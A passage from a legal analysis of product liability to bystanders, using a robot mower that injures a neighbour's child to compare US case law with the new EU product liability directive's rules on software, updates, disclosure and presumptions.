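The obstacle was the requirement of privity, a direct contract between the injured person and the seller. It goes back to the English case *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842). Wright had agreed with the Postmaster General to keep a mail coach in repair. The coach broke down and injured its driver, Winterbottom, who lost his case because he had no contract with Wright. Winterbottom was using the coach, so he was not a bystander, but Cochran (1993) explains in *Dangerous Products and Injured Bystanders* that the same rule kept bystanders out of court.

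New York's highest court abandoned the privity requirement for negligence claims in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). A defective wheel on MacPherson's car had injured him. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. According to the case summary in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, the court concluded that Buick's liability extended beyond the immediate purchaser. Other states followed, and in time bystanders could sue careless makers too. They still had to prove the carelessness, which is hard for someone who doesn't know how the product was made.

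In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body that publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, proposed to spare customers that task. Under section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts, a seller is liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer", even if the seller took all possible care. Many state courts adopted the section. The Institute took no position on bystanders. It conceded that there might be no essential reason to exclude them, but said that consumers had pressed for the rule and that there was no comparable demand to protect "casual strangers".

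Several courts soon went further. One of the first cases about a mower was *Sills v. Massey-Ferguson, Inc.* (1969), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana. Paul Sills had gone to a dealer in July 1966 to buy a car, and a rotary mower was running behind a tractor on the premises. According to his complaint, the mower picked up a bolt and threw it about 150 feet into his jaw. Massey-Ferguson asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that Sills was only a bystander.

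The judge refused. He held that a person 150 feet from such a mower was foreseeably in danger if its design was defective, and that it would be unjust to turn Sills away because he happened to be "standing by rather than using" the mower. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and did not decide whether the mower was defective or whether the bolt had flown as Sills described.

One passage in the ruling would help a maker. The judge accepted that warning the general public is difficult, and thought that a warning to the user might be enough. A company like Robomow, which tells owners to fence an open lawn or stay with the mower, could rely on this. The defence is weak if the company can foresee that many owners will do neither, but a jury would have to decide that.

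Two weeks after *Sills*, the Supreme Court of California decided *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), the best-known case on bystanders. Sandra Elmore had owned her Rambler station wagon for six weeks when a driver behind her saw strong sparks under it. Her car swerved across the road and hit another, killing its driver. The trial judge ended the claims from both cars before they reached the jury.

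The Supreme Court of California reversed the trial judge. The evidence allowed a jury to infer that the drive shaft had come loose because of a defect present when the dealer sold the car. Like Elmore, the people in the other car could sue both the maker and the dealer in strict liability. The court wrote that bystanders, if anything, deserve greater protection than buyers, because buyers can inspect a product and choose a reputable maker and shop, while bystanders usually can't do either.

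The argument overstates what buyers can do, since few people could find a loose drive shaft by inspecting a new car. It also goes further than the decision, which gave bystanders only the same right as buyers. But the contrast between buyers and bystanders is fair for a robot mower. The owner could at least have read a test report before he bought it, while the child's parents may not have known that he owned one.

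Pennsylvania took much longer to reach the question. In *Berrier v. Simplicity Manufacturing, Inc.* (2009), a case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, a grandfather had reversed a riding mower over a girl's foot. Her parents argued that the mower should have had protection against such accidents, such as a device that stops it mowing in reverse. The federal judges had to predict what Pennsylvania's Supreme Court would do, and they expected it to adopt the newer Restatement (Third), published in 1998, which covers harm to "persons" and not only to users and consumers. They therefore overturned a ruling in the maker's favour, as Henson (2009) reported in *3rd Circ. Revives Liability Suit Over Girl's Lost Foot*.

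The prediction proved wrong when the Pennsylvania court expressly refused to adopt the Restatement (Third) in *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014), according to *A World After Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2017). That refusal removed the ground on which the federal judges had let the Berriers sue, although a state can protect bystanders under the older Restatement, as California did.

### How near a bystander has to be

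Some products injure people who never go near the machine. *Quinn v. GE*, which the Supreme Court of Maryland issued on 27 April 2026, concerned Jo Ann Allen. Her husband had installed asbestos insulation on two General Electric turbines at a power station in 1963 and 1964. He had nowhere to change after work, so he wore his dusty clothes home, and every other day she shook them out and washed them. She never visited the site. She later developed mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, and her estate's representative blamed the dust.

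General Electric argued that strict liability did not reach her. It defined a bystander as "someone present when and where the products at issue were used". A court in Washington, D.C., which was hearing the case under Maryland law, asked Maryland's judges whether a bystander who claims that a design was defective must also prove that the seller owed her a duty. That would have been an extra element on top of the four that Maryland already requires:

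1. The product was defective when it left the seller's control.
2. It was unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer.
3. The defect caused the injury.
4. The product was expected to reach the consumer without substantial change, and did.

The judges narrowed the question to people in Allen's position and held that they do not have to prove duty in a strict-liability design claim. The holding covers members of a worker's household who say that asbestos dust from his clothes injured them through no fault of their own. They must prove the same four elements as any other plaintiff, with themselves in the consumer's place.

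The court also agreed with *Valk v. Rangaswamy* (1988), in which a lower Maryland court held that strict liability protects people who neither bought nor used the product. In that case, a county dump truck hit a car, and a steel arm on the truck's snowplough hitch went through the driver's door and killed him. General Electric read *Valk* as protecting only people present while someone was using the product. The Supreme Court disagreed, but it did not define "bystander" itself or decide whether bystanders must prove more when the product is not asbestos.

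So *Quinn* does not formally decide the case of the neighbour's child. But the child is in a stronger position than Allen was, because she was present while the mower was running and so meets even General Electric's definition.

The Maryland judges required contact with the product that the seller could have foreseen. In California and Kentucky, as they read the law, a bystander must instead show that the *injury* was foreseeable. A blade that cuts a foot is plainly contact, but a stone thrown into someone's eye is less clear, because Allen allegedly breathed in part of the product itself, whereas the bolt in *Sills* had never been part of the mower. A maker might argue that being hit by a thrown object is not contact with the product, though it would be strange to deny a claim for that reason.

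Maryland does require proof of duty when the claim is that a seller failed to warn. In 2013 the same court rejected a warning claim from a woman who had been exposed to asbestos on her grandfather's clothes, partly because the maker had no practical way to warn her at the time. A bystander in Maryland is therefore usually better off arguing that the mower needed a different design than that its box needed another label, and the design argument is also more likely to protect other toddlers.

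### Design tests made for buyers

The hardest element is usually the defect. A manufacturing defect, such as a loose blade guard on one mower, is a departure from the maker's own plan. A design defect is in the plan itself, so the court needs some other way to judge it. Vetri, in *Order Out of Chaos*, found no strong consensus among the states on how to do so. Twerski and Henderson, who drafted the Restatement (Third) on product liability, had claimed in 1998 that courts had reached one. The argument continues, and Keating (2024) asks in his title *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?*

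| Test | When a design is defective |
|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | It is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect |
| Risk-benefit | Its risks outweigh its benefits |
| Restatement (Third) | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe |

States also differ on which side bears the burden of proof. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff in California could use either of the first two tests, and under the risk-benefit test the maker had to justify its design. Alaska adopted the same approach. Elsewhere the injured person generally has to prove that the design was defective.

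Cochran argues that strict liability still contains rules, such as the consumer expectations test, that make sense only between a seller and a buyer. A buyer who knows that a mower is dangerous can refuse it or accept the danger for a lower price, but the child next door can do neither. Yet if buyers expect from reading Robomow's manual that the mower might hurt a child, the design could pass the test.

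A court could instead ask what an ordinary neighbour would expect, presumably that the mower will stay on its owner's lawn. That test would be fairer to bystanders, but it would not help much with technical questions, since most neighbours have no expectation about how quickly a blade should stop.

Cochran also objects to the inherent characteristics rule, which excuses a maker if no safer design could have removed the danger. Under the Restatement (Second), for example, good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous merely because it makes some people drunk. The example leaves out the people whom drunk drivers kill. Defenders of the rule say courts should respect the choice of an informed buyer, who can judge better than a jury whether the benefits are worth the risks. Cochran replies that this argument holds only if the price includes the harm to everyone else.

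The third rule he criticizes is the patent danger rule, under which a maker is not liable for an obvious danger. He cites *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* as a case that applied the rule to a bystander. In that case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit rejected a claim against the maker of a speeding car. The Supreme Court of California took the opposite view in 1970, after an earth-moving machine whose driver could not see behind him killed a man. It reasoned that people behind such a machine are in just as much danger whether or not its buyer noticed the blind spot.

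Cochran is right about all three rules, but they matter to different degrees for a robot mower. By 1993 most courts had already dropped the patent danger rule for both buyers and bystanders. The inherent characteristics rule protects the maker only from claims about the danger that remains after every feasible improvement. The consumer expectations test is the most likely to hurt the child's claim, and where a state offers a choice, the child's lawyer would probably prefer the test that compares risks with benefits.

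### Taking the mower to court

Suppose the earlier example's figures are in dollars. The family argues that the maker should have fitted the $40 sensor, which cuts the probability of injuring a neighbour's child from 0.0003 to 0.0001.

**Defect and safer design.** The sensor prevents $80 of expected harm for $40, so a jury that compares risks with benefits should find the design without it defective. The maker can reply that if the sensor stops the mower at every tall weed, and owners would pay $50 to avoid that nuisance, its total cost is $90 and the design without it passes. The family would need an expert to challenge the $50 figure and to estimate how often such mowers hurt children. The maker probably has the best records of both, so it matters who has the burden of proof.

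Rival products are often the most persuasive evidence that a safer design was feasible. In Stiftung Warentest's 2018 test, two mowers ran over the feet of a simulated crawling child, and the other six did not. The makers of those two would struggle to convince a jury that nobody knew how to prevent it.

**Causation.** In a civil case, the family must also show that the missing sensor more likely than not caused this injury. The sensor prevents two of every three injuries, so without other evidence there is a 67% chance that it would have saved this child's foot. But suppose a cheaper sensor cost $15 and cut the probability of injury only from 0.0003 to 0.0002. It would still be worth fitting, because it would prevent $40 of expected harm, but it would prevent only one injury in three, so no family could win on the statistics alone. They would need evidence about the accident itself, such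 as where the child was sitting and whether the sensor would have had a clear view of her.

The owner may have helped cause the accident by leaving the boundary open. The judge in *Sills* noted that under Indiana law the basic question is still whether the injury was reasonably foreseeable, even when another person's act contributed to it. A maker that tells owners to build fences has foreseen that some lawns lack them. How much the owner's carelessness reduces the maker's payment is a separate question of shared fault.

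**Condition of the mower.** The defect must have existed when the mower was sold. The plaintiffs in *Elmore* proved this with circumstantial evidence, which is encouraging for bystanders. Their engineer, who examined the wreck about eight days after the crash, testified that neither normal wear nor anything the driver did would make a drive shaft fall off after 2,700 miles, so the fault was probably there from the start.

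Evidence from a mower is easier to lose. The mower may record its route and the state of its sensors, but the owner could wipe those records by resetting it, and an automatic update could replace the software that was running at the time. The family's lawyer should ask the owner at once to switch the mower off, disconnect it and keep it, and should also ask the maker to preserve any data on its own servers.

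**Injury** is the simplest element to prove, because the surgeons will have recorded the damage. The amount of compensation is harder to settle, since a four-year-old may need more operations as she grows and nobody knows what work she would have done.

The family may want to sue the shop as well. In *Elmore* the court noted that a retailer is sometimes the only business the injured person can realistically sue, and that it can press the maker to improve the product. Suing the shop would help if an obscure foreign company made the mower. Many states have since passed laws that protect retailers who did nothing to cause the defect, though these often make an exception when the court lacks jurisdiction over the maker.

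### What passing a safety standard proves

The maker will probably want to tell the jury that its mower met the international standard. Most American courts allow this and let the jury decide how much weight to give it, but Pennsylvania has been stricter. *A World After Tincher v. Omega Flex* describes evidence of industry standards as a particular difficulty there, because it belongs to the law of negligence. Such evidence suggests that the maker behaved reasonably, while strict liability is supposed to concern the product.

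In *Tincher*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court seemed to weaken that objection by accepting that strict liability includes ideas from negligence. But in *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2023), it upheld a judge's decision to keep such evidence from the jury in a case about a scaffold.

A standard is useful evidence for jurors because it shows what engineers thought feasible, and because its tests describe the product itself as well as its makers' conduct. But jurors may treat a certificate as settling the case. The Pennsylvania rule avoids this by withholding useful information. It would be better to admit the evidence and have experts explain what the tests leave out.

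The safety standards for mowers leave out a good deal. A mower that reached a toddler half a metre inside her own garden might have complied with the European standard, but that proves little about whether the standard's boundary limit is reasonable. If the maker sold the mower before the kneeling-child test existed, compliance is almost no evidence of how safe the mower is around a child's foot. Compliance is much better evidence when the drafters considered the hazard and tested for it realistically.

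Failing the standard is stronger evidence than passing it. If a mower ran onto the model foot in a test that its rivals passed, the family has evidence of both a defect and a safer alternative. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, even a company that complies with a binding federal safety rule may still be liable under state law.

### Whether software counts as a product

Strict liability applies to products, which the Restatement (Third) defines as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. A robot mower clearly qualifies. Its software is part of its design, so the family can argue that the mower is defective because the software classifies a crouching child as a bush. They do not need to show that the software would be a product if sold alone.

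The question is harder if the fault is in separate software, such as a phone app that draws the boundary or a mapping service on a remote server. American courts have no uniform answer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed for defects in the app, but not for the ideas it expressed. By that reasoning, a fault in how a mapping app calculates a boundary looks like a product defect. Another court might call the same app a service, and the family would then have to prove negligence.

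Updates create a timing problem. Maryland's elements require that the defect existed when the product left the seller's control and that the product arrived without substantial change. Suppose the mower was safe when the owner bought it in 2024, but an update in 2026 made it worse at recognizing children. The maker could argue that the defect did not exist at the time of sale.

That defence would be unattractive, because the maker made the change. The family could answer that a mower is still partly under its maker's control while the maker can rewrite its software, or that the update was a new product with its own date of delivery. Both answers are sensible, but they stretch a rule written for goods that leave the factory once. A negligence claim is safer. The family would need to show that the maker released the update without testing it properly, and the maker's test records might prove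 that.

The family faces the opposite difficulty if the maker never sent an update. If better detection software became available only after the sale, the mower's lack of it does not show that the original design was defective. The family would have to persuade the court that the maker had a duty to improve mowers it had already sold.

### Paying bystanders without proof of a defect

Suppose the maker did fit the $40 sensor, the mower has no defects, and nobody could have designed a better one. One such mower in 10,000 will still injure a neighbour's child. If the owner was careful too, the family recovers nothing. The mower's price also leaves out the $40 of harm that each mower is still expected to do to neighbours.

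Cochran suggests that makers of dangerous products should pay injured bystanders even if there is no defect, as long as a substantial part of the population does not use the product. He borrows an idea from the legal theorist George Fletcher. Drivers create similar risks for one another, so Fletcher sees no compelling reason to make one pay another when neither is at fault. But he argues that someone who imposes a greater and different kind of risk on others should pay for the harm, even after acting reasonably. For example, a family without a robot mower is exposed to the danger of a neighbor's mower but does not benefit from the time it saves.

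Cochran also argues that it would be paternalistic to make customers insure themselves against injury through the price of every product, but that making them insure the people they endanger is different. Most states already require this of drivers. If the user could have prevented the accident more cheaply than the maker, Cochran would let the maker recover the damages from the user. That keeps some pressure on careless users, but it achieves little when they have no money.

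Cochran models his proposal on the rule for abnormally dangerous activities. Under that rule, a company that stores explosives must compensate neighbours harmed by an explosion, however careful it was, and a judge decides which activities the rule covers. Cochran would have judges also decide which products to cover, so that juries would not have to weigh the benefits of alcohol or guns against the deaths they cause.

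Henderson and Twerski (1991), in *Closing the American Products Liability Frontier*, argued that courts could not run a system of product liability that did not require a defect. They thought product liability depends on that requirement. Without it, courts would struggle to decide which product had caused an accident and how much its user was to blame, and makers would remain liable for products long past their useful lives. For example, a child might trip over a parked mower, or a ten-year-old machine might hurt someone because its sensor had worn out.

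Henderson and Twerski also expected higher prices for new products to encourage people to keep older and possibly more dangerous ones. A charge at the time of sale is also the same for everyone, so an owner who mows a small fenced garden once a week would pay as much as one who runs his machine every day beside a playground. They preferred to leave losses with users who cannot prove a defect, because those who use a product most then bear most of its risk.

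Cochran's best reply is that this last argument works only for users. An owner who mows every day does not bear the extra risk to the girl next door. He also expects bystander claims to raise prices much less than claims by everyone. According to Cochran, Henderson and Twerski estimated that paying injured smokers would add $2 to $3 to a packet of cigarettes. He cites about 300,000 deaths a year among smokers and between 2,490 and 5,160 among people who breathed their smoke. If each death cost the makers the same amount, bystander claims would add about two to five cents a packet.

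This comparison is less reassuring for robot mowers, because nobody has to stand beside one to use it and bystanders may account for a large share of the injuries. But the added price in the example is only $40 on a $1,040 mower, which would not make many people go back to an old petrol one.

The model of abnormally dangerous activities fits poorly. Courts ask whether an activity carries a high risk that care cannot remove, and whether it is uncommon. Mowing a lawn is common, and a one-in-10,000 chance of an injury over a machine's life is far less dangerous than storing dynamite. Cochran's own examples are cigarettes, alcohol and guns, which do much more damage.

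Legislatures have also resisted liability without a defect. Henderson and Twerski list three decisions from the 1980s that imposed some form of it on makers of asbestos, cheap handguns and above-ground swimming pools, and legislators in all three states overturned them. Cochran hoped that courts would act because legislators pay little attention to bystanders, but these reversals suggest that judges cannot extend liability far without legislators' support.

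Henderson and Twerski argue persuasively that abolishing the defect requirement for products in general would be difficult. Their objections are weaker against a narrow statute that makes the maker pay when a robot mower's moving blade injures someone outside the owner's property. It would usually be obvious which machine caused the injury, and the statute could set an age after which the maker was no longer responsible. They mainly argued that courts could not manage liability without a defect, and they left open whether a legislature could design a workable compensation scheme.

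## Bringing a bystander's claim under the new European directive

In the European Union, the injured child's family will have to prove that the mower was defective, much as an American family would. But *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a product liability directive from 1985, will give them more help with the evidence and rule out some of the maker's arguments about software that American courts have yet to settle.

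The new directive covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The first published version gave the date as 9 December. Because the 1985 directive covers only products placed on the market before 9 December, neither directive would have covered a mower that reached the market on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap.

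A company places a mower on the market when it first supplies that mower in the EU, whether to a shop or to a user. If an importer delivered a mower to a shop in November 2026, the old directive covers it, even if nobody buys it until the following summer. It also covers the robot mowers already in European gardens, unless a later update changes one so much that it counts as a new product.

### Which countries are ready

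The directive binds governments, which had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. As of late summer, Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Slovakia and the Netherlands already had bills in parliament in the summer and may have passed them since. In Austria, where a mower injured the baby in Carinthia, the government had still not submitted a bill to parliament by 4 December.

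The delay matters because the directive does not apply directly in member states, as Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. A family in a late country would have to rely on that country's existing law. The European Commission can take proceedings against late governments, as it did over several other directives in September 2026, when it gave the governments two months to respond (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026). Such proceedings may speed up the next law, but they do not compensate the family for the child's surgery.

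### Who can claim, and for which losses

The directive gives a right to compensation to "any natural person" who suffers damage caused by a defective product. The neighbour's child has the same right as the owner. So does a gardener working next door, who seems to fall outside the definition of a consumer in the EU's product safety regulation. The child's parents can claim on her behalf, and a health insurer that has paid for her operations may be able to claim the money back. If her mother became ill from the shock, whether she could also claim would depend on national law.

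| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Medical costs and lost earnings | Yes |
| Medically recognized psychological injury | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | Only as far as national law allows |
| Damage to the neighbours' garden furniture | Yes |
| Damage to tools that a gardener uses only for work | No |
| Loss of private data | Yes, if it costs the victim money |
| Financial loss without any injury or damage | No |

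Under the old rules, victims had to cover the first €500 of property damage. The new directive removes this threshold, so the family could claim for a €40 paddling pool. It also bars countries from capping what a company owes the victim, which matters much more to a four-year-old who may need treatment for decades.

Compensation for pain and suffering could still differ greatly between countries. Freeman and colleagues report that Germany's draft law allowed it under general civil-law principles.

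### Whether the mower was defective

Software is a product under the directive whether it runs inside the mower, on the owner's phone or on a remote server. The company that develops it and the provider of an AI system both count as manufacturers. So the family does not have to argue about whether an app that draws the mower's boundary is a product or a service.

A digital service, such as a signal that corrects the mower's satellite position, counts as a component if the mower could not perform one of its functions without it. The maker is liable for a fault in such a service if it supplies the service itself or has agreed to another company supplying it. An ordinary internet connection does not count, but a mower that becomes dangerous when the connection drops may itself be defective.

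Volunteers who publish free navigation code outside any business are exempt, but a maker that builds their code into its mower is liable for any faults in it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. According to the directive's preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them as the articles do, this means the safety that the public at large may expect. This test suits bystanders better than one based on buyers' expectations, because the public includes the neighbours, who could reasonably expect a mower to stay on its owner's lawn. Unlike claimants in some American states, the family does not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, although evidence of one would help to persuade the court.

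The directive's list of circumstances that a court should consider includes the needs of the product's intended users but does not mention bystanders. A court can still take bystanders into account, since it must consider all the circumstances, but naming them would have made this certain.

The maker may cite its instructions to fence the lawn. These are relevant, but under the directive's preamble a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The maker may also argue that the mower met the European standard. Meeting the standard gives the mower a presumption of conformity with machinery law, but the directive does not similarly presume that the mower is free of defects.

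A maker has a defence if the defect results from complying with legal requirements, but this would rarely help here. The standard allows a mower to overrun its boundary by its own length but does not require it to, so the maker was free to design a mower that turned sooner.

A better mower on the market does not by itself prove that this one was defective. But a court may treat a mower as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. Countries must also publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, so a lawyer for a child injured later should be able to find the earlier case.

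### When the maker changes the software

A maker normally escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. For a connected mower, the directive removes most of this defence. The maker remains liable for defects in software, updates and digital services under its control, and a mower stays under the maker's control for as long as the maker can send it updates. This solves the timing problem an American family faces when an update makes a safe mower dangerous.

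A court must also consider how a mower's ability to learn after the sale affects its safety. According to the preamble, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. A maker therefore could not defend itself by saying that the mower had learned by itself to drive through the neighbour's flower bed.

Missing updates are harder to judge. A maker cannot use the defence if the defect is due to a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". But the preamble discusses such updates mainly in connection with hacking, adds that the directive creates no duty to provide updates, and allows older products to remain less advanced than newer ones. If a mower's camera gradually stops recognizing children as its lens yellows, a software update that corrects this maintains safety. A maker that merely develops a better detector for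 next year's model probably does not have to give it to existing owners.

An owner who ignores an update can leave the child with less protection. According to the preamble, the maker should not be liable for a missing security update if installing it was beyond the maker's control, for example because the owner did not install it. If the mower was already defective when sold, the owner's failure to install a repair should not excuse the maker. If the mower was safe when sold and became unsafe only because the owner refused the update, the family may have a claim only against the owner. The maker's case would be weaker if it could have stopped the mower from starting until the update was in place.

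An update can make a mower a new product in law if it is a substantial modification. It qualifies if product safety rules treat it as substantial. Where those rules set no threshold, the update must change the mower's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create or increase a hazard. The preamble treats the modified product as reaching the market on the day of the change. A substantial modification could therefore bring a mower from 2024 under the new directive, but a routine correction to its navigation would not.

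### A claim after a navigation update

Suppose an importer supplies a mower to a shop in March 2027. In June 2028 the maker sends the mower a new navigation program, and a week later the mower crosses the boundary and cuts the child's foot. Her family must prove that she was injured, that the mower was defective, and that the defect caused the injury.

The suspicious timing of the update proves little by itself. If the maker sends an update every four weeks, about a quarter of accidents will happen in the week after an update by chance alone. The family needs to know what the update changed and how other mowers behaved after receiving it, and only the maker is likely to know that.

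**Disclosure.** Once the family has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. Medical records, photographs of the strip of grass that the mower cut on the wrong side of the boundary, and a screenshot showing the date of the update might be enough. The family could then ask for:

- the mower's record of its position, speed and sensor readings on the day
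- a description of what the update changed, and the maker's tests of it
- reports of other mowers crossing their boundaries before and after the update
- the maker's assessment of the risk to people outside the lawn

The request must be necessary and proportionate, so the family could not demand every document about the mower. A court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read them. It can also require the maker to present technical data in a form the family can understand. According to the preamble, the maker may have to compile new documents from its records, which would help the family if those records contain millions of lines of sensor readings.

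Countries are implementing the disclosure rules differently. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft expressly allows courts to order newly compiled documents, while Finland's only lets them decide how a party presents existing evidence and rules out fines. In every country, though, if a maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, courts presume that its product was defective.

The maker can also ask for evidence, such as footage from the family's garden camera. But the directive does not regulate disclosure by people who are not parties to the case. If the family has not sued the owner, they need to rely on national law to obtain his mower or the phone on which he drew its boundary.

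**Presuming a defect.** A court must also presume a defect if the mower did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use. A mower that drove five metres into the next garden with its blade turning would be a good example of an obvious malfunction, but one that went half a metre too far would be a poor example because the European standard may allow it. That standard is voluntary, so failing one of its tests would not automatically breach a mandatory requirement, but it would be strong evidence that the mower did not meet the safety requirements in machinery law.

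The directive also helps if the case is too complex to prove in the usual way. If the family still faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both after disclosure, it only has to show that they are likely, and the court must then presume them. According to the preamble, machine learning can cause such difficulties, and the family should not have to explain how the AI system works.

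To see how this might help, suppose the disclosed records show that two in every 100,000 mowers crossed their boundary each week before the update and ten did so afterwards. If nothing else changed, eight of every ten later crossings would not have happened without the update. The probability that it caused this one is then

(10 − 2)/10 = 80%.

An 80% probability might be too low for a court that normally requires near-certainty, but it should be enough to show that the update was a likely cause. If the rate had risen only from two to three, the probability would be 33%, and the family would do better to argue that the mower had been unsafe all along.

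Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier to show excessive difficulties, according to Reed Smith. That would help bystanders, but it may conflict with the directive, which does not let countries vary this rule.

Once the family has established a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury if the injury is of a kind "typically consistent" with it. A cut foot is consistent with a fault that drives a mower into a garden where children play.

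This rule may also help in the earlier example of a $15 sensor that would prevent only one injury in three. An American family could not win that case on the statistics alone. The article seems to favour a European family, because a foot injury is typically consistent with the lack of a sensor for detecting feet. The preamble is stricter, because it refers to damage that the defect typically *causes*, and two of the three injuries would have happened even with the sensor. Courts will have to decide which reading to follow.

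The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. If the mower's records showed that the owner had moved the boundary onto the neighbours' lawn that morning, the update would no longer be the obvious explanation.

### The maker's defences and the owner's carelessness

The maker might argue that nobody could have discovered the fault. This development-risk defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the maker knew. It would rarely excuse a navigation fault that a week of test drives would have revealed. The defence is more plausible when an AI system fails in a way no researcher has seen before.

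The article is unclear about which date matters, because it refers to the state of knowledge when the product reached the market "or" while it was under the maker's control. A maker might argue that it only has to show that the fault was undiscoverable at the time of sale. One passage of the preamble mentions only the period of control, which would give makers a better reason to keep investigating their products, but another mentions both, as the article does. Countries may also restrict the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to do without it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

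The owner's carelessness does not reduce what the maker owes the child, because Article 13 rules out any reduction when a defect and the "act or omission of a third party" together cause the damage. Suppose the update was defective, but the owner had also left a hole in his fence. The maker would have to pay the whole €400,000 and could then try to recover part of it from the owner if national law allowed. If he had only €100,000, the maker rather than the child would bear any shortfall. This protects the child well and comes close to the combined rule suggested earlier for mowers, but it applies only when there is a defect.

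A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was at fault. An owner who put his hand under the deck could lose part of his claim. On a plain reading, the parents' failure to watch the child would not reduce her compensation, because she is not responsible for them.

### Finding a company that can pay

The maker may be on another continent, so the directive makes other companies liable as well:

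| Company | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Maker, or a firm that puts its own brand on the mower | Whenever the mower is defective |
| Maker of a component, such as the camera software | If its defective component made the mower defective and the mower's maker had agreed to its use |
| Importer, or the maker's authorized representative | If the maker is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment service, which stores and dispatches goods for sellers | If the maker is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there |
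| Shop | If the family cannot identify a liable company in the EU and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of their request |
| Online marketplace | On the same terms as a shop, but only if an average consumer would have thought that it, or a trader under its control, was supplying the mower |

When several companies are liable for the same injury, the family can claim the full amount from any of them. The companies can then settle among themselves who should bear it.

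A bystander may struggle even to begin this search, because only the owner knows where he bought the mower. Suppose he ordered it from a foreign trader through a marketplace that made clear the trader was independent, and the mower came by post. Postal services are not liable, and the marketplace probably would not be either, so the family might have nobody to sue in the EU. The same problem arises if the only importer is bankrupt. Countries may, but need not, create compensation schemes for such victims, and the directive does not require companies to carry insurance.

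The family has three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the injury, the defect and a company liable for it. They must also sue within ten years of the day the mower reached the market, or within 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. For the mower in the example, the ten-year deadline falls in March 2037, so a child it injured in February of that year would have only about a month to start a case. National law may pause the three-year period for a child, but the directive does not provide for pausing the ten-year one. An ordinary update does not restart the ten years, even though it shows that the maker still controls the machine.

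### The cost to makers

Freeman and colleagues, whose law firm advises companies on the directive, expect it to lead to more claims and warn that published judgments could encourage further lawsuits. More claims are not necessarily bad, because makers have too little reason to fit a worthwhile sensor if few injured families claim. The risk is weak claims that cost a lot to defend. The main protection against them is that a family must present a plausible case before it can demand the maker's records.

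Makers have a stronger complaint about confidentiality. Reed Smith warns that disclosure could reach companies' communications with their own in-house lawyers, which many member states do not treat as privileged. Under the preamble, courts should protect privileged information, but this helps little where national law gives these communications no privilege. A company that fears disclosure might stop writing down its safety concerns, which would be bad for bystanders. Countries could prevent this by protecting legal advice while leaving test results and accident reports open to disclosure.

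A maker could also object that the presumptions force it to prove its innocence. But under the directive, the family must first prove a specific fact, such as an obvious malfunction, or show that a defect is likely. The objection has some force for machine learning, because the maker may be no better able than the family to explain why the system failed. Even so, the maker chose to sell the system, and it can run tests and keep records that the family cannot.

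The directive may affect small software firms most. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, argues that the new liability matters more to such firms than the EU's AI Act does. The directive lets a small software firm agree with a mower maker that the maker will not recover the cost of a claim from it. The injured child could still sue either company despite the agreement. Freeman and colleagues report that Germany and Slovakia left the rule allowing such agreements out of their draft laws, Germany because it considered existing contract law sufficient.

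### Harm the directive leaves out

The directive does not cover injuries to wild hedgehogs, because they are neither natural persons nor anyone's property. A family might be able to claim for damage to property if a mower killed their pet rabbit, but a rescue centre could not recover the cost of treating an injured hedgehog. Neighbours also cannot claim under the directive for loss of privacy if a mower's camera films them in their garden, though they may be able to under data protection law.

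The directive also leaves out injuries from mowers that have no defect. If a mower has the best available sensor and still injures one child in 10,000, the maker owes that child nothing unless the court decides that the public is entitled to expect a safer mower. The preamble calls the system "no-fault liability", but this means only that the family does not have to prove the maker was careless.

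National law still governs claims against the owner. If he drew the boundary across the neighbours' lawn and the mower followed it exactly, the child may have a claim against him for carelessness. The directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions would not help her prove it, because they apply only to claims about defective products.

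## Dividing blame between the user and the machine's maker

When a robot mower injures someone, its maker will usually blame the owner for ignoring the instructions by leaving the boundary open, ignoring an alert or going indoors. If the owner was the one hurt, it seems fair to reduce his compensation for his own carelessness. But if the mower injured a neighbour's child who did nothing careless, blaming the owner means she has to collect most of her compensation from a man who may have no money.

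Under the new European directive, an owner's carelessness does not reduce what the maker of a defective mower owes an injured bystander. In the United States, the rule varies from state to state.

### What the child collects

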